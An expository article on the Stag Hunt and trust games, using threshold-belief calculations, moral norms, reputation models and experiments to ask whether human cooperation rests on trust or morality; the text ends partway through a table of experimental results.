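# Stag Hunt and trust games as tests of whether cooperation rests on trust or on moral norms

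## The two games and the possible reasons to cooperate

The Stag Hunt and the trust game come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between a small, safe reward (the hare) and a larger one (the stag) that they win only if both choose it. Economists also call it the assurance game, a name that goes back to Amartya Sen. In the trust game, or investment game, one player (the investor) may send money to a second player (the trustee), who receives more than the investor sent and then decides how much to return.

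In both games, players can earn more by cooperating than by acting alone, and researchers use the games to study why people risk cooperating. A player may expect the partner to cooperate, or may not mind the risk. Some players care about the partner's payoff or the combined payoff, some think cooperating is right, and some want others to know they cooperated. These reasons are hard to tell apart because they can all lead to the same choice.

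### Rousseau's hunters and Skyrms's claim

The hunting story comes from the *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), in which Jean-Jacques Rousseau guessed at how early humans came to live in society. He supposed that they banded together only when a need was pressing, and only for as long as it lasted. When they hunted a deer, each man understood that he had to keep his position. But if a hare passed within reach, he went after it "without scruple" and cared little that his companions lost their prey. In Rousseau's account, he left because early humans "did not even dream about tomorrow", not because he doubted the other hunters.

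In modern game theory's version of Rousseau's stag hunt, the hunters think ahead, know what a share of the deer is worth, and wonder what the others will do. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, concede that Rousseau credited his hunters with much less rationality than their own model requires.

In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) used the revised story as a model of the social contract. He assumed that nobody can catch a deer alone, that the chance of catching a hare does not depend on anyone else, and that a deer is worth much more than a hare. He found the same structure in two of David Hume's examples. In one, two men in a boat each pull an oar, and if one stops, the other's effort is wasted. In the other, two neighbours agree to drain a meadow they share, because each can see that the project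 will collapse if he fails to do his part. Hume added that a thousand people could hardly manage such an agreement.

Skyrms concluded from this that "the viability of cooperation depends on mutual beliefs, and rests on trust", though he presented the claim as a description of what Hume had seen. The sentence is not in the earlier version of the chapter, his presidential address *The Stag Hunt* (2001), but the address already made the more careful point that rational players "need a measure of trust" to reach the better outcome. How much trust they need depends on the payoffs.

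### The Stag Hunt in numbers

Suppose the hunters play once, for money, without talking or seeing each other's choice. If both hunt stag, each gets 15. A lone stag hunter gets 0. Anyone who hunts hare gets 10, whatever the partner does. The first number in each cell below is the first player's payoff.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First player hunts stag | 15, 15 | 0, 10 |
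| First player hunts hare | 10, 0 | 10, 10 |

Jansson and Eriksson (2015), in *Cooperation and Shared Beliefs about Trust in the Assurance Game*, used these payoffs multiplied by ten, in Swedish kronor.

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. The Stag Hunt has two: both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare. A player who changes alone drops from 15 to 10 in the first case and from 10 to 0 in the second. If one hunts stag and the other hare, either player would gain by changing alone, so that pair is not an equilibrium.

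In a 1988 book, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used two criteria to decide which equilibrium sensible players should end up in. The first is payoff dominance. One equilibrium payoff-dominates the other if it gives every player a higher payoff. Here the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant because each player gets 15 instead of 10.

The second is risk dominance, which picks out the equilibrium that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. It is the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose by being the only one to switch. Each player would lose 5 by switching from the stag equilibrium and 10 by switching from the hare equilibrium, so the products are 25 and 100, and hare is risk-dominant. A player who wrongly guesses that the partner will hunt stag loses 10, while one who wrongly guesses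 hare loses only 5.

A second way to reach the same answer matters more for the experiments. Let *p* be the probability a player assigns to the partner hunting stag. Hunting stag then earns 15 × *p* on average, and hunting hare earns 10 for certain. For a player who cares only about average earnings, stag is worth hunting when *p* is at least 10/15, or two thirds. This is the threshold belief, the lowest probability of the partner cooperating at which cooperating is worthwhile. A player who has no idea what the partner will do, and so puts the chance at one half, expects 7.5 from stag and should hunt hare.

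In a game like this one, where both players face the same payoffs, hare is risk-dominant exactly when the threshold is above 0.5. If a hare were worth only 6, the threshold would fall to 0.4 and stag would satisfy both criteria. Skyrms's own numbers (4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare, 0 for a lone stag hunter) put the threshold at 0.75, so the criteria conflict more sharply than in the running example.

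The same arithmetic supports Hume's remark about the thousand neighbours. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, but the hunt succeeds only if everybody holds his post, and each hunter decides independently. A hunter must then be about 96 percent sure of each of the other nine in a party of ten, and 99.96 percent sure of each of the others in a party of a thousand.

Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though Harsanyi later reversed the order. A common argument for their original ranking is that the players know they would agree to hunt stag if they could talk, so they can reach that conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson find this unconvincing because it comes close to assuming that the two players reason as one mind. In their counterexample, you are offered a bet that wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if the stranger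 declines. Both of you gain if you both accept, but your expected payoff from accepting is positive only if the stranger is more than 90 percent likely to accept. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

They also show how a very small uncertainty can lead two careful reasoners to hunt hare. Suppose that each hunter estimates the value of a hare with a slight error. A hunter whose estimate is above 15 hunts hare regardless of what the partner does. If a hunter's estimate is just under 15, the partner's is about as likely to be higher as lower. There is then a roughly even chance that the partner will hunt hare, so hunting stag is worth about 7.5 at most, and this hunter hunts hare too. The same reasoning then applies to a hunter with a slightly lower estimate, and so on down to an estimate of 7.5. If a hare is worth 10, both therefore hunt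 hare, however small the errors. The result depends on the two estimates being linked through the same true value. If each hunter merely has a small, independent chance of finding an unusually good hare, hunting stag can survive as an equilibrium.

In the Stag Hunt, neither player gains by letting the other down. A partner who was sure that the first player would hunt stag would do the same out of self-interest, so the first player has to worry about whether the partner doubts them. Jansson and Eriksson base their experiments on this regress, in which it is rational to rely on the other player only to the extent that one believes the other player relies on oneself.

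### A matching trust game and a lottery

The worry in the trust game is different. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995) introduced the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, and EconPort's *Investment Game* gives the usual rules. The investor and trustee each start with $10. The investor sends any part of the $10 to the trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee gives back as much or as little as he likes.

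A simplified version of the trust game fits the Stag Hunt example. The investor has 10 and either keeps it or sends all of it. If she sends it, it becomes 30, and the trustee, who starts with nothing, returns either 15 or 0. Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. A trustee who cares only about his own money keeps the 30. An investor who foresees this keeps her 10, so they finish with 10 and 0 when they could have had 15 each. If both players are selfish and know this about each other, the trust game can only end this way, but in the Stag Hunt they could still cooperate.

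In the third situation, a person chooses alone between a sure 10 and a lottery ticket that pays either 15 or 0. The possible payoffs for the person who moves first are the same in all three situations.

| | Stag Hunt | Trust game | Lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe choice | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky choice, success | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Risky choice, failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold belief | two thirds | two thirds | two thirds |
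| Cause of failure | the partner doubts, and hunts hare | the trustee gains 15 by keeping the money | chance |
| Other person's payoff after success | 15 | 15 | none |
| Other person's payoff after failure | 10 | 30 | none |

Someone who considered only her own payoffs and the probability of success would treat the three alike. If people take the risk more readily in one than in another at the same odds, something besides the odds affects their choice.

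The cause of failure also changes what "trust" means. In the trust game, the investor depends on the trustee to give up money, and a trustee who keeps it exploits her. Jansson and Eriksson point out that neither player can exploit the other in the Stag Hunt, because the players' interests align. One could fairly object that expecting a person to do what is best for himself does not count as trust. In the broad sense, trust means choosing to depend on another person because one expects them to cooperate, and this covers both games. But a player has to assume much less about the other person in the Stag Hunt, so evidence about trust in one game does not carry over to the other without argument.

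### How the Prisoner's Dilemma differs

Most research on cooperation has used a third game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, which differs from the Stag Hunt table in one payoff. A player who hunts hare while the partner hunts stag now gets 20 instead of 10, and the choices are called "defect" (hare) and "cooperate" (stag). If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 20 and cooperating earns 15. If the partner defects, defecting earns 10 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting is better in both cases, so there is no threshold belief, and even complete confidence in the partner gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate.

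Skyrms (2009), in *Evolution and the social contract*, uses two men in a rowing boat to distinguish the games. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, and they are in a Stag Hunt. If they sit one behind the other with a pair of oars each, either man can bring the boat home alone. Both will still row if a hot dinner is waiting across the lake. Without the dinner, each would rather leave the work to the other, and they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

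Capraro, Rodriguez-Lara and Ruiz-Martos, in *Preferences for efficiency, rather than preferences for morality, drive cooperation*, describe cooperation as costly in the Prisoner's Dilemma and risky in the Stag Hunt. The boundary between the two games is less firm than the tables suggest. A hare hunter might do slightly better when the partner hunts stag, because there is less competition for hares, and Skyrms still counts that as a Stag Hunt if the effect is small. In the running example the boundary is 15, since players are tempted to defect once a lone hare hunter earns more than that.

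### The reasons a player might have

Skyrms's claim concerns cooperation based on expectation, where a player hunts stag, or sends the money, because she thinks the other player is likely enough to cooperate. The choice expresses trust only if she makes it for this reason. An investor who sends 10 as a present, not caring whether anything comes back, makes the same move without trusting anybody. The expectation may be a general view that most people are honest, or it may concern this partner in this game. It may also come from ordinary experience. In Skyrms's models of social networks, stag hunters learn from experience to seek each other out, and people in such a network would have good grounds for confidence in their partners. Skyrms (2008) concludes in *Trust, risk, and the social contract* that we need not postulate an inborn disposition to trust.

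Two players with the same expectation can choose differently if one minds risk more. A cautious person might refuse the lottery at a 70 percent chance of winning, although it pays more on average than the sure 10, and the same caution would keep her from hunting stag. Some people may be willing to gamble on chance but reluctant to gamble on a person. Betrayal aversion means disliking a loss more when another person's choice causes it than when bad luck does. It fits the trust game best, because there the trustee profits from the investor's loss. In Stag Hunt, a partner who hunts hare also lets the stag hunter down, but gains nothing from the stag hunter's loss.

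Concern for other people takes several forms. An altruist wants the partner to have more. Someone averse to inequality wants the two payoffs to be close. Someone with an efficiency preference wants a larger total payoff, whoever receives it. In the trust game, sending the money raises the total from 10 to 30 even if the trustee keeps it all. In the stag hunt, two stag hunters make a total of 30 and two hare hunters make 20, but a stag hunter and a hare hunter make only 10. A person who wants the largest total can therefore send the money whatever the trustee will do, but needs some confidence in the partner before hunting stag.

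The trustee's choice also needs explaining, since he faces no risk by the time he makes it. He may return money out of altruism, a dislike of inequality, or reciprocity, which means repaying a kindness because it was a kindness. EconPort's page lists all three as rival explanations.

A moral norm is a rule that people believe is right and disapprove of breaking. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) lists internalised norms, social preferences and the "warm glow" of having been kind as possible reasons why people trust and repay trust when neither earns them money. Following a norm differs from altruism because it depends on whether an act is right rather than on how much each person ends up with. In practice, the two often lead to the same choice.

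It is debatable whether any moral norm applies to the Stag Hunt. Capraro and colleagues note that hunting stag involves no sacrifice when the partner does the same, so there may be little in it to praise morally, but that a utilitarian would call it right because it produces the most welfare. If a norm does apply, it could be unconditional, requiring a player to hunt stag even if her partner will probably hunt hare. It could also be conditional ("do your part if they do theirs"), in which case she needs to know what her partner will do. For someone with a conditional norm, cooperation rests on both trust and morality.

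Finally, people may cooperate because of how others might respond later. The same partner may return the favour, or third parties may hear of it. Indirect reciprocity is help repaid through third parties. In its downstream form, people help those known to have helped others, which gives everyone a reason to want a good reputation. In its upstream form, people help others because somebody has helped them. To rule out these reasons, Berg and colleagues had their subjects play once, under a double-blind procedure that, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, guaranteed complete anonymity.

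Players who expect to meet again may still need trust. In Skyrms's worked example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect; a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. After every round there is a 60 percent chance of another. Each player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects and defects from then on. Over the whole series, two conditional cooperators earn 5 each on average and two constant defectors 2.5 each. When the types meet, the defector averages 4.5 and the cooperator 1.5, which makes the repeated game a Stag Hunt. Compared with constant defection, conditional cooperation gains 0.5 against a conditional cooperator and loses 1 against a constant defector, so it is the better choice only for a player who thinks the chance of meeting a cooperator is at least two thirds.

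## What each reason to cooperate predicts

A player who cares only about her average earnings hunts stag when she thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that her partner will too. Risk aversion, concern for the partner, a sense of duty and the desire for a good reputation all change this threshold, and the size of each change can be calculated with simple algebra. An experimenter who knows what a player believes and sees what she chooses can work out which motives would explain the choice, though often more than one would.

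### Thresholds in the Stag Hunt

As before, the payoffs are 15 for a shared stag, 0 for a lone stag hunter, and 10 for a hare, and *p* is the player's estimate of the chance that her partner hunts stag.

Economists usually model risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra unit of money adds less than the one before. If utility is the square root of money, a payoff of 15 is worth 3.87 and a payoff of 10 is worth 3.16. Stag is then the better choice only when *p* is at least 3.16/3.87, or 0.816. Someone with these preferences who is 75 percent sure that her partner will hunt stag therefore hunts hare.

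Betrayal aversion also raises the threshold. If being let down by her partner feels as bad to a player as losing a further *d*, she needs *p* to be at least (10 + *d*)/(15 + *d*) to hunt stag, which is 0.75 when *d* is 5. Unlike risk aversion, betrayal aversion doesn't affect her choice between a sure 10 and a lottery ticket, because a lottery involves no partner who could let her down.

Concern for the partner lowers the threshold. Suppose a player values each unit of her partner's money at *w* units of her own. If he hunts hare, he gets 10 whatever she does, so her concern for him gives her no reason to prefer either option. If he hunts stag, she can raise his payoff from 0 to 15 by joining him, which is worth 15*w* to her. She therefore hunts stag when *p* is at least 10/(15(1 + *w*)). At *w* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.444. A player with a pure efficiency preference counts both payoffs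 equally (*w* = 1), so her threshold is one third.

A dislike of inequality can raise or lower the threshold, because a lone stag hunter ends up 10 behind and a lone hare hunter 10 ahead. If each unit behind lowers the player's utility by *u* and each unit ahead lowers it by *v*, the threshold is (10 + 10*u*)/(15 + 10*u* + 10*v*). This is above two thirds if she minds being behind more than twice as much as being ahead, and below two thirds if she minds being behind less than twice as much.

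Someone who thinks hunting stag is right gets a moral reward from it, *m*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. If her norm is unconditional, she gets *m* whatever her partner does. Stag is then worth 15*p* + *m*, and she chooses it when *p* is at least (10 − *m*)/15. A reward of 5 lowers the threshold to one third. Once *m* reaches 10, she hunts stag even if she is certain her partner won't.

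If her norm applies only when others follow it, she gets *m* only when she and her partner both hunt stag, and the threshold is 10/(15 + *m*). The threshold is the same if *m* is instead the guilt she would feel at hunting hare while he hunted stag. However large *m* is, she never hunts stag with a partner who is certain to hunt hare.

This is the altruist's formula with *m* in place of 15*w*. An altruist with *w* = 0.5 and a conditional norm follower with *m* = 7.5 both have a threshold of 0.444, so they make the same choice at every belief, and measuring beliefs more accurately would not help to tell them apart. Few people care more about a stranger than about themselves, so *w* is rarely above 1. Altruism with *w* no higher than 1 cannot bring the threshold below one third, but a strong conditional norm can bring it close to zero. To tell the two apart above one third, an experimenter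 has to change something other than beliefs, such as how much the partner stands to gain, which matters to an altruist but need not matter to someone following a rule.

An unconditional norm with *m* = 3.33 also produces a threshold of 0.444 in this game, but changing the value of a hare distinguishes it from altruism and a conditional norm. With a hare worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 0.111 for the unconditional norm follower and to 0.222 for the altruist and the conditional norm follower.

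Motives can also cancel out. A player with a conditional norm worth 5 who loses an extra 10 when a partner lets her down has a threshold of exactly two thirds, the same as a player with neither motive. An experimenter who saw only their choices and beliefs could not tell the two players apart.

### The same motives in the trust game

In the simplified trust game, the investor either keeps 10 or sends it to the trustee, who then receives 30 and returns either 15 or nothing. Here *p* is the investor's estimate of the chance that he returns 15. Her own possible payoffs are the same as in the Stag Hunt, so most of the thresholds carry over. The threshold for concern for the partner changes because a trustee who cheats ends up with 30, which an altruistic investor values. Sending is worth 15*p* + *w*(15*p* + 30(1 − *p*)) to her and keeping is worth 10, so the threshold is (10 − 30*w*)/(15(1 −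 *w*)) when *w* is below 1. At *w* = 0.2, the threshold is one third. From *w* = 1/3 upwards, she sends the money even if she is certain that the trustee will return nothing.

| Motive | Stag Hunt | Trust game | Example (Stag Hunt; trust game) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own average earnings | 10/15 | 10/15 | 0.667; 0.667 |
| Risk aversion, square-root utility | √10/√15 | √10/√15 | 0.816; 0.816 |
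| Betrayal aversion | (10 + *d*)/(15 + *d*) | (10 + *d*)/(15 + *d*) | *d* = 5: 0.75; 0.75 |
| Concern for the partner | 10/(15(1 + *w*)) | (10 − 30*w*)/(15(1 − *w*)) | *w* = 0.2: 0.556; 0.333 |
| Dislike of inequality | (10 + 10*u*)/(15 + 10*u* + 10*v*) | (10 + 30*u* − 10*v*)/(15 + 30*u*) | *u* = 0.5, *v* = 0.25: 0.667; 0.75 |
| Unconditional norm | (10 − *m*)/15 | (10 − *m*)/15 | *m* = 5: 0.333; 0.333 |
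| Conditional norm | 10/(15 + *m*) | 10/(15 + *m*) | *m* = 5: 0.5; 0.5 |

The equal entries for betrayal aversion assume that *d* is the same in both games, although it is probably larger in the trust game.

The trustee knows what the investor did, so his choice does not depend on a belief about her action. Returning 15 leaves the total at 30, so an efficiency preference gives him no reason to do it. An altruist returns the money only if he values the investor's money as highly as his own. A moral norm is enough if *m* is at least 15. A dislike of inequality is enough if each unit of his lead over her lowers his utility by at least half a unit.

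If everybody in a population has *w* = 0.4, every investor sends the money and every trustee keeps it. The investors know this and still send it, so the amount sent is as high as it can be even though nobody trusts anybody.

Cooperation at *p* = 0 therefore has different explanations in the two games. An investor who sends money to someone certain to keep it may simply want that person to have it. In the Stag Hunt, the same sacrifice benefits nobody, since a partner who hunts hare gets 10 either way. Altruism, efficiency and a conditional norm cannot explain it, so the remaining explanation is an unconditional duty. An experimenter would still have to rule out that the player misunderstood the game, misreported her beliefs, or wanted to impress an observer.

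### Norms that depend on what others do

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, uses "moral" only for norms that people follow unconditionally and calls conditional ones "social norms". Her test is whether people accept what others do as an excuse. They accept "nobody pays" as a reason for not paying one's dues, but they don't excuse a soldier who killed prisoners because his comrades did. She grants that one can dispute how sharp the distinction is. A person who hunts stag only when a partner is likely to join may sincerely think it right to do one's share when others do theirs. The important question for an experiment is whether the norm is conditional, whatever one calls it.

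In Bicchieri's definition, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they hold two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough other people conform. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to conform, and may punish those who don't. A convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate, needs only the empirical expectation.

In the Stag Hunt, *p* is an empirical expectation about one person. On Bicchieri's account, *m* is above zero only for a player who believes that others think she ought to hunt stag. This suggests a way to tell norm followers from altruists. If an experimenter convinced players that nobody thought they ought to hunt stag, without changing *p*, a norm follower's threshold would rise back to two thirds and an altruist's would not change.

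A player's own moral opinions matter less on this view. According to Bicchieri, many psychological studies find no correlation between what people personally think is right and what they do, even for honesty. People's behavior correlates more reliably with what they think their group approves of, and she predicts that they will follow the group's opinion when it conflicts with their own. If she is right, researchers will learn little about why players hunted stag by asking them whether hunting it is right.

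Bicchieri also argues that a norm of cooperation changes the game. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing that the partner always cooperates only makes defection more tempting. Once a norm exists, people who defect against a cooperator face punishment or guilt, so the same knowledge becomes a reason to cooperate. Bicchieri ranks outcomes without assigning them numbers, but the running example can illustrate the argument numerically. In its Prisoner's Dilemma version, defecting against a cooperator earns 20. A penalty of 10 reduces that to 10, which makes the game identical to the Stag Hunt, with its threshold of two thirds. A penalty of 15 lowers the threshold to one half. With a penalty below 5, the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma.

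It is less clear how Bicchieri would classify stag hunting itself. She places conventions in situations where people's interests agree, and norms in situations where individual and group interests conflict. By that criterion, hunting stag is a convention. But she also says that someone who departs from a widely shared convention hurts mainly himself, while someone who breaks a norm hurts others, and a hunter who leaves his post reduces his partner's payoff by 15. Bicchieri discusses a similar case, in which two people have settled on a signalling code that only one of them likes. She concludes that one cannot tell from the payoffs whether they are following a convention or a norm, and has to find out the players' reasons.

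Norms and beliefs also interact across a population. Suppose 45 percent of people hunt stag out of unconditional duty, 25 percent are altruists with a threshold of 0.444, and 30 percent are selfish with a threshold of two thirds, and everyone knows these figures. The 45 percent exceed the altruists' threshold, so the altruists hunt stag too. That raises the total to 70 percent, which exceeds the selfish players' threshold, so everyone hunts stag. The selfish players cooperate because they trust the others, and they have reason to trust them because many of the others are moral. If only 40 percent acted from duty, they would be too few to bring in the altruists, although everyone would still hunt stag if everyone expected it.

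### Models of reputation

Most theories of reputation use the donation game, in which a donor can give up an amount *c* so that a recipient gains a larger amount *b*. In a single round, the donor is better off refusing. In the models, people play many rounds with changing partners, and observers label each donor good or bad according to a shared rule. Later donors use these labels to decide whom to help.

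Under image scoring, the first rule theorists studied, a donor who helps is labelled good and a donor who refuses is labelled bad, even if the recipient is bad. Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by *c* = 1 and raises the recipient's by *b* = 3. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that if donors help only good recipients, and observers ignore a donor's previous label, a good label is worth exactly *b* in the long run. This is because a player is a recipient once, on average, between turns as donor, and a good label brings help on that occasion. A donor who refuses a bad recipient therefore saves 1 but loses 3, so she does better to help. But if everybody helps bad recipients as well as good ones, a good label is worth nothing, and players who never help anyone come out ahead.

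Okada (2020), in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity*, calls this the scoring dilemma. Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, describe a more forgiving version, generous scoring, that can sustain full cooperation in the donation game. This cooperation is fragile because a player neither gains nor loses by abandoning generous scoring. Still, the result makes it a little too strong to say, as Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay (2024) do in *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity*, that scoring leads to a population that only ever defects.

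The usual remedy is to take account of whom the donor refused. Morsky and colleagues compare five rules:

| Rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Staying | good | bad | no change | no change |
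| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |

Under simple standing, a donor can refuse a bad recipient and keep her good name, which removes the scoring dilemma. Stern judging goes further, because a donor who helps a bad person becomes bad herself. This rule evolved in the model presented in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006). The paper describes the rule as implacable in punishing but prompt to forgive, and sees its lack of ambiguity as support for the idea that simple rules often succeed in evolution. Both simple standing and stern judging can tolerate a good deal of error if everyone shares the same opinion of each person. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the stability condition of Glynatsi and colleagues holds as long as observers mislabel a donor less than a third of the time.

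If observers also consider the donor's own previous label, there are 4,096 ways to combine a rule for acting with a rule for judging. The theorists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight, called the "leading eight", that produce full cooperation when errors are rare and that resist invasion by a few people who act differently. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, summarise what the eight have in common. Good people help each other and stay good, while anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person refuses to help a bad one and stays good, and a bad person can become good again by helping a good one.

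The eight rules differ only in how a donor is judged in three cases: when a good donor helps a bad recipient, when a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and when a bad donor refuses to help one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules, and all of them work whenever *b* is larger than *c*. They include simple standing, staying and stern judging. Murase and Hilbe find sixteen further rules that work only when *b* is more than twice *c*. Oddly, under these rules a bad person regains a good reputation by refusing to help a good one.

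Selfish players would follow the leading eight because they benefit from doing so. Nobody in these models has to think that helping is right, even though the rules closely resemble moral norms, with their justified punishment, apology and forgiveness. Evidence that people judge each other by such rules is therefore not evidence that they cooperate out of moral conviction.

The thresholds show the same ambiguity. Suppose a Stag Hunt player expects onlookers to reward or blame her later. If they give her credit worth *r* for hunting stag whatever her partner does, as image scorers would, her threshold is (10 − *r*)/15, just as for an unconditional norm. If they blame her only for hunting hare while her partner hunts stag, and the blame lowers her payoff by *r*, her threshold is 10/(15 + *r*), just as for a conditional norm. Reputation and moral norms predict different thresholds when nobody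 can find out what she did, because *r* then disappears and a sincere moral reward does not. Upstream reciprocity would also continue in secret, but it should vary with how others have recently treated the player.

### How reputation turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt

Suppose the members of a community pair off with new partners in every round, and each person can pay 1 to give the partner 3. In a single round, two helpers gain 2 each, and two people who refuse get 0. If only one person helps, the helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Now suppose each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another, so the community plays five rounds on average. Everyone starts with a good reputation, observers use the staying rule, and each person either follows the reputation rule (help the good, refuse the bad) or never helps.

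If everyone follows the rule, each person earns 2 a round, or 10 in all. If one person in a group of followers never helps, she gains 3 in the first round and nothing after that, because the others then know her as bad. If one follower is in a group of people who never help, she loses 1 in the first round and refuses to help them from then on.

| | All others follow the rule | All others never help |
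| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the rule | 10 | −1 |
| Never help | 3 | 0 |

Following the rule is now the best response to people who follow it, and never helping is the best response to people who never help, so the game has become a Stag Hunt. If *p* is the chance that all the others follow the rule, following it is worthwhile when 10*p* − (1 − *p*) ≥ 3*p*, or *p* ≥ 1/8. In this example, the threshold is the same if *p* is instead the share of the community that follows the rule.

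Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, write out such payoffs for repeated play between the same two people. In a 2020 correction, they add that reputation produces the same payoffs. If the chance of another round is *k*, the threshold is *c*(1 − *k*)/((*b* − *c*)*k*). In the example, the threshold is one half when *k* is 0.5, and the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma when *k* is 1/3 or less.

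Reputation can reduce how often the same two people have to meet for cooperation to last. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cooperation under Hübner and colleagues' formula for direct reciprocity requires at least a 1 in 3 chance that a pair will meet again. In a community of 50 people who observe each other without error, reputation can sustain cooperation when that chance is only 1 in 99. This advantage shrinks as observers make more mistakes and disappears once they misread a third of the actions they see.

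Even when the threshold is as low as 1/8, a player who is sure that nobody else will follow the rule has no reason to follow it herself. Skyrms discusses this using Thomas Hobbes's Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break a promise when he benefits from it. Hobbes answered that others would only admit such a man to society by mistake. Skyrms points out that this answer works only on someone who believes that the others are not fools themselves. A player who cooperates for the sake of her reputation is thus also relying on others to reward people with good reputations and refuse those with bad ones. To that extent, reputation and trust are not competing explanations.

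Limiting players to two strategies is a simplification. The forum post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* points out that repeated play is a different game with many more options, since players can react to what happened earlier. It also considers games with several equilibria, where people may prefer different ones and fail to settle on any. The economist Ken Binmore sees morality as a way of choosing between equilibria, and Skyrms (2022) examines this idea for repeated games in *The Social Contract, The Game of Life*. If Binmore is right, a shared moral norm could affect cooperation by raising *p*, even among people who get no moral reward from following it.

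### Reputation when the game is already a Stag Hunt

Cooperation in the Stag Hunt is an equilibrium even in a single round, so it is not obvious what reputation could add. In *Indirect reciprocity in three types of social dilemmas*, Nakamura and Ohtsuki (2014) tested all 256 rules for judging a player by her action, her partner's action and her partner's reputation. They applied each rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Snowdrift game, in which each player would rather do the opposite of what the partner does. A successful rule had to produce nearly full cooperation among reciprocators, who cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and protect them against small numbers of people who behaved differently. In the Stag Hunt, reciprocators also had to withstand defectors better than unconditional cooperators do.

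Twelve rules worked in at least one game. Eight worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game, six in the Stag Hunt, and two in all three. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, observers have to condemn every defection against a good partner, because defecting earns a higher payoff. In the Stag Hunt, they can condemn only some of these defections, for example those where the partner defected too, because a person who hunts hare while everyone else hunts stag is already worse off than the others. However, under all six rules that work in the Stag Hunt, observers condemn a player who cooperates with a bad partner when that partner also cooperates.

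Reputation helps here by letting stag hunters avoid wasted hunts. A reciprocator who meets a known hare hunter hunts hare and gets 10, while an unconditional stag hunter gets nothing. Let *q* be the share of hare hunters who still have a good reputation. In the 15/10/0 game, reciprocators do at least as well as hare hunters when they make up at least 2*q*/(1 + 2*q) of the population. If every hare hunter has a good reputation, reputation carries no information and this threshold is the usual two thirds. If half of them do, the threshold falls to one half.

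The value of *q* depends on the rule and on how many reciprocators there are, since hare hunters can regain a good reputation by defecting against each other. With no errors, Nakamura and Ohtsuki's equations give a critical share of reciprocators of about 42 percent under either of the two rules that work in all three games. A selfish player who knew that half the population were reciprocators would therefore join them if she could learn people's reputations, but would hunt hare if everyone were anonymous. Knowing other people's reputations would be enough to change her behaviour, even if she had no concern for her own.

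## Adults in the Stag Hunt when payoffs and beliefs are changed

Capraro and colleagues point out that most experiments on why adults cooperate in the Stag Hunt have changed the payoffs. Others have changed what players know about each other, let them talk, sorted them into groups, or made them hurry. Players usually choose between options with neutral names such as A and B, so only the experimenters describe the choice as "hunting stag".

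### Payoffs

Early results conflicted. In 1992, Cooper and colleagues published the first Stag Hunt experiment, with a threshold belief of 0.8. About 57 percent of players hunted stag in the first round and 3 percent in the last, and Cooper's team concluded that "coordination failures always occur". In *Playing safe in coordination games* (2003), Schmidt, Shupp and colleagues varied risk dominance and payoff dominance across four games with thresholds of 0.5 or 0.75. The share hunting stag rose slightly, from 61 to 66 percent, which they took as support for payoff dominance.

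Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled data from eight experiments with 970 players and found that neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance predicts play by itself. When stag was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, most players hunted it by the eighth round. When it was only payoff-dominant, some groups ended with everyone hunting stag and others with no one hunting it. The threshold predicted play better. More people hunted stag when it was lower, and this relationship grew stronger with experience.

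Nearly three quarters of those older games had thresholds between two thirds and 0.8, so Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new experiment with a wider range. Students at Brown University played 16 Stag Hunts side by side in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. In every game, each player earned 90 if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare. If one hunted stag and the other hare, both players' payoffs varied across games. Six of the 16 games show the pattern.

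| Lone hare hunter gets | Lone stag hunter gets | Threshold belief | Hunted stag, round 1 | Hunted stag, round 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |
| 25 | 10 | 0.43 | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 30 | 0.55 | 56% | 36% |
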